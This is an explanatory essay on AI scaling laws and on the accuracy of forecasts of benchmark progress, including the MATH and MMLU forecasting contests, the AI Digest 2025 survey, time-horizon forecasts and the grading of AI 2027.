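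Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others, to check that real networks can behave this way. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. Networks that were larger or had more data learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask had its own sudden drop in loss, while the average loss followed a power law.

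The pattern is less clear in real language. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, Michaud and colleagues found that predictions of some words improved suddenly at one size, but predictions of most words improved over several sizes. They suggest that the gradually improving predictions draw on many skills at once. This is plausible, but gradual learning of a single skill would look much the same. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), their theoretical model accurately predicts how fast loss falls as models grow but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training.

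### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

If improvement with scale is regular enough, researchers should be able to predict a large model's test results before training it. The cleanest method is to train a series of smaller models under the same conditions and extrapolate from their results. This is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues (2024) instead derived observational scaling laws, which relate training computation to test results across published models from different developers. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) lists this work among several studies showing that researchers can predict large models' abilities from those of small ones. It attributes earlier failures to do so to the choice of scoring rule.

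Existing models differ in more than computation, however. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes later work on one other difference, whether developers had trained their models on the kind of task being tested. Newer models have often had more of this training, so an analyst may attribute to computation a gain that came from the training. This can make the relationship between computation and performance seem more predictable than it is.

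Later tests of prediction have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data on how test results relate to training loss. Straight-line scaling laws, which earlier studies had reported, fit closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found performance more predictable. A simple power law accurately described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided that the amount of training text per parameter stayed the same. The two results are compatible because prediction can work well within a carefully controlled series of models and fail when the data or the test changes. Developers usually change both between generations.

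Another approach is to have a program learn the shapes of the curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does this because some tasks improve steadily with scale, while others level off or get worse. Its program learned from the earlier results of many open models and predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curve. Even the simpler method is therefore fairly accurate on average, but the error could still be large on a task where a skill appears suddenly.

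### Training computation from GPT-3 to GPT-5

These findings would be easier to apply to model generations if each generation were simply a larger version of the last. The early GPT models came close to this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the usual increase at about a hundredfold per release. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a forum post, also gives a roughly hundredfold increase in training computation from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then a tenfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

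When computation grows a hundredfold between releases, a gradual improvement can look sudden. In the earlier example of 20-token answers, a hundredfold increase in model size raised the score from 2% to 37%, and a model in between scored 14%. Customers who saw only the first and last models could not tell whether the score had risen smoothly or jumped.

GPT-5 broke the pattern of increasing training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that its final training run took less computation than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The ECI scores from September 2026 show that the size of a training run is a poor guide to how much a model improves.

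| Step | Change in training computation | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | about 10 times as much | 11.4 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | less than before | 12.4 |

The second gain was slightly larger and came in six months instead of two years. A scaling law based on training computation alone would have predicted a small decline. More computation could still have been helping, however. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated the benefit of scale from eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, released within eight months, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its size predicted. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improvements in methods.

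The final training run is also only part of the computation used to develop a model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation in total than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research computation was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments. Progress between generations could therefore follow research spending quite closely even when it doesn't follow the size of the final run.

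Thresholds in training loss are hard to apply to recent generations for a similar reason. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 ECI points higher than V3, although both models started from the same pretraining on text. Models with equal pretraining loss can therefore differ by about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Du and colleagues compared models that had only been pretrained, and warned that further training could change the results.

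The findings on chance probably apply more widely, because no developer can afford to train its largest model from 200 seeds. Whether a particular skill appears in one release or the next could depend on luck. Luck should matter much less for an index that combines many skills. If 100 equally important skills each had a 50% chance of appearing, independently of one another, between 45 and 55 of them would usually appear.

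Developers can also add data for a skill they want, so that whether a model learns it depends less on chance. Zhao and colleagues changed only the share of MMLU questions in the training data, and models went from almost always failing to use the answer format to using it reliably.

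## Forecasts made before the results were known

Analysts who fit a curve to past scores can choose a shape that suits the data, but people who publish a forecast before the next models come out can't adjust it to suit the new results. If progress is steady, extending the earlier trend should roughly predict the next generation's scores.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. But a forecast can also fail on a steady trend if the forecaster has the rate wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects a score to rise by 10 points a year. In one case, it rises by 15 points every year. In the other, it rises by 10 points a year, plus a one-off jump of 10 points in the second year. The table shows how many points too low the forecasts are if the forecaster predicts all four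 years at the start, and if they make a new forecast each year from the latest score.

| Year | Wrong rate, forecasts from the start | Wrong rate, new forecast each year | Jump, forecasts from the start | Jump, new forecast each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A forecast can be 10 points too low after two years either because the forecaster assumed too slow a rate of progress or because progress jumped, so a single miss can't show which mistake the forecaster made. If the rate was wrong, new forecasts keep missing in the same direction until the forecaster corrects it. A jump causes one large miss, after which forecasts that start from the new level are right again.

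### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Its 60 to 70 participants predicted the highest scores models would reach on tests including MMLU and MATH by 30 June of each of the next four years. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The combined forecast for MATH was 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025.

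On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google published a MATH score of 50.3% for Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical text. Forecasters had not expected a score that high for almost three more years. If Google had published a day later, the record on the due date would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high instead of too low. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and Minerva's 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

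In a forecasting contest, the forecast for the 2022 MMLU score was 57.1%. The actual score was 67.5%, outside the forecasters' 90% interval. The forecasts were within 4 points of the results on the contest's two vision tests, which covered recognizing actions in videos and resisting manipulated images.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares forecasts that Steinhardt published in July 2022 with the results from the following June. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did.

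The forecast errors on MATH look like the result of a jump, since forecasts that started from Minerva's score were about right. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.6 in the ten months up to Minerva and by 0.8 in the year after it, while the original forecast implied rises of about 0.7 and 0.6. The errors on MMLU look more like the result of assuming too slow a rate of progress, at least for the Hypermind forecasters, who were far too low again in the second year. In July 2022 their median forecast was 72.5%, which Steinhardt called too low because combining two existing models should already give about 74%, and GPT-4 then scored 86%.

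Steinhardt had also written down his reasons in advance, listing several possible improvements that together might add 14 points to the MATH score. Most of them happened. He mainly overlooked that larger models would also be trained on more data. A gain from several moderate improvements is easier to predict than one that depends on a single advance, because no one improvement has to happen on time.

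The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a larger tournament in 2022 also underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, were further off than specialists. In the first round, they gave only a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on MATH by 2024, a level that Minerva had nearly reached. Some specialists may have been closer simply because they had heard of Minerva in time for their forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, including those on pandemics and nuclear war.

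### Extrapolation from release dates

These forecasters could use any method they liked. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested fixed formulas instead. Their main method has two steps:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

Here x is a model's release date, y is its benchmark score, and z is its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The first step predicts the rating from the release date, using a straight line fitted to the best models. The second step predicts the benchmark score from the rating, using an S-shaped curve fitted to all models.

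To choose a forecasting method, the researchers fitted six versions to older models and used them to predict the scores of newer ones, with 38 models and six benchmarks in total. Some versions used training computation instead of the date as their starting point, and some used a combined benchmark score instead of Elo. The table gives the typical error for the best models. An error of 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

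| Middle step | Starting from the release date | Starting from training computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Combined benchmark score | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The two best forecasting methods both start from a model's release date. The date reflects both better training methods and larger training runs, although it doesn't show how a developer trained a particular model. These tests covered periods as short as two months, so they give little idea of how large the errors would be a year ahead.

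Pimpale and colleagues based their real forecasts on Elo ratings because nearly every leading model had one. In February 2025, they predicted the best scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) and RE-Bench (where a score of 1 matches human experts). For SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% with their own simple harness and 87% with the best public ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already shown a similar gap, scoring 33% with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best.

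They warned that their forecasts might be too low, because almost all the models behind them came from before reasoning models.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, asked people to predict some of the same scores. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, a period that included OpenAI's announcement of o3, 421 people responded (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The extrapolations in the table come from Pimpale and colleagues and use results from the best public harnesses where available.

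| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Extrapolation | Survey median | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the formula and the survey gave nearly the same forecasts, with the same errors. Epoch AI suggests that respondents underestimated Cybench partly because they didn't extrapolate and partly because they expected developers not to publish high hacking scores. The failure to extrapolate can't explain much, since a formal extrapolation was also 16 points too low. Pimpale's team noted that developers had put little effort into improving existing models' Cybench results, so later effort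 may have added to the gain.

Judgement did much better than extrapolation on RE-Bench. The extrapolation put expert-level performance around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, but Gemini 3 Pro passed that level in 2025 on the five problems it attempted, out of seven. The extrapolation was at a disadvantage because its RE-Bench data came from tests with little tuning of the harness. Several of the more optimistic survey respondents correctly argued that reasoning models would be well suited to such tasks.

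Respondents could also give 80% intervals. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these contained the result, so respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. This is a small test, though, because there were only five benchmarks and everyone who answered a question was scored against the same result. Half of the respondents expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, but those who expected this later predicted the benchmarks about as well.

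The survey's forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. In log-odds, that miss was about as large as the 12.6-point miss on OSWorld. Faulty tasks in the benchmark may partly explain it. Epoch AI doubted this, but OpenAI's later audit implies a ceiling of about 84%, which is below the forecast. Some respondents had reasoned that scores usually climb quickly to saturation once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. That is a sensible rule, but forecasts based on it depend heavily on the benchmark's real maximum score.

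OSWorld, a test of computer use, had a different problem. Its makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and later rewrote a tenth of the instructions, and another tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. The survey's respondents therefore forecast scores on one version of the test but were judged on a rather different one, and nobody knows how much of the forecasting error this explains.

On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before o3 was announced was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterward was about 10% above. The announcement raised the best score from 2% to 24% within a month, and the next year added only 17 points. In log-odds, the gains were 2.7 and then 0.8, almost the same pattern as on MATH. But the 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, and Epoch AI never measured more than about 19% for o3. The benchmark was also only weeks old, so there was hardly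 any earlier trend to compare the jump with.

### Experts who expected slower progress

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast AI scores on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these figures, GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

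The apparent five-year error rests on a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. According to a reader's comment below the article, four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The problems also change over time, and the institute counts the best score on any version, so one unusually easy set could permanently raise the result.

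The panel's forecast for time horizons is a better test of the expected rate. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the length of the longest task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a starting record of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

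Even before the new result came in, the experts' median forecast implied slower growth than METR had measured in the past. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 255 days would mean a doubling about every 216 days, compared with an average of 197 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. The 131-day rate would have given 5.8 hours. After the new result, the median could be right only if the record rose by less than 10% in almost eight months. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened, so part of the progress the experts were forecasting had already happened but had not yet been measured.

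Cotra was also too cautious in January 2026, when she predicted what the 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 gave slightly under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. The 131-day doubling time that METR published two weeks later would have given about 45 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. Neither forecast was easy to check, because both were beyond the range that METR's task suite could measure reliably.

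### AI 2027 and slower progress than predicted

Some forecasts underestimated AI progress, but at least one overestimated it. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

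That figure depends heavily on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, and others are about revenue or company valuations, so the total only partly measures how capable models were.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was a fifth of the one expected. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace expected in the central version of the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the group's originally published graph, which contained an error. Falling behind the scenario doesn't mean that progress slowed, because the scenario assumed a fast pace.

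*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) raised the estimate to 70 to 90%. This is weak evidence of a speed-up, because the new grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The forecasters also now think they overestimated how much AI was helping software research when the scenario began. Starting from too high a level can make progress seem behind schedule even if the predicted rate was right.

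People at the AI Futures Project made errors in both directions. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 in the AI Digest survey, although he overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Two colleagues overestimated progress on RE-Bench. The group did relatively well on Cybench, where most respondents underestimated progress.

### Missed jumps and wrong rates

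The two clearest jumps on the tests covered by these forecasts were in mathematics. Minerva and o3 each raised the score on a very hard test far above its starting level in one step. Both jumps followed a change in training, with more mathematical text for Minerva and training in long reasoning for o3. Forecasts made after each jump were roughly right, but one good forecast each time is limited evidence of steady progress, especially since the survey's 40% forecast for FrontierMath combined answers from before and after o3. A correct forecast of the year-end score also doesn't show whether models improved evenly during the year.

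The errors in time-horizon forecasts look more like the result of assuming the wrong rate of progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how its author came to this view. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above the author's expectations. That alone was not very informative, since some models should be fairly large jumps. Opus 4.6 then beat expectations that already took those two models into account.

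Forecasters also seem to have set the rate somewhat too low for the combined indices. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues projected that the best models would keep improving by 0.55 units a year, or roughly 12 points on the ECI. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by about 16 points a year. The later trend line for reasoning models had a faster rate, and GPT-6 Astra fell within its prediction interval.

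Forecasters could make these tests much more informative by naming the exact benchmark version and testing harness in advance. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones, but found that new benchmark versions didn't always keep the same scale and that testing methods changed. Many of the repeated results also came from a few sources, so several apparently successful forecasts may depend on the same measurements.

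Neither extrapolation nor judgement was reliably more accurate than the other. People who had seen o3 correctly expected higher scores on RE-Bench than a formula based mostly on older models predicted. But in early 2026 many experts relied on their sense of the long-run pace, and simply extending the trend since 2023 would have been more accurate.
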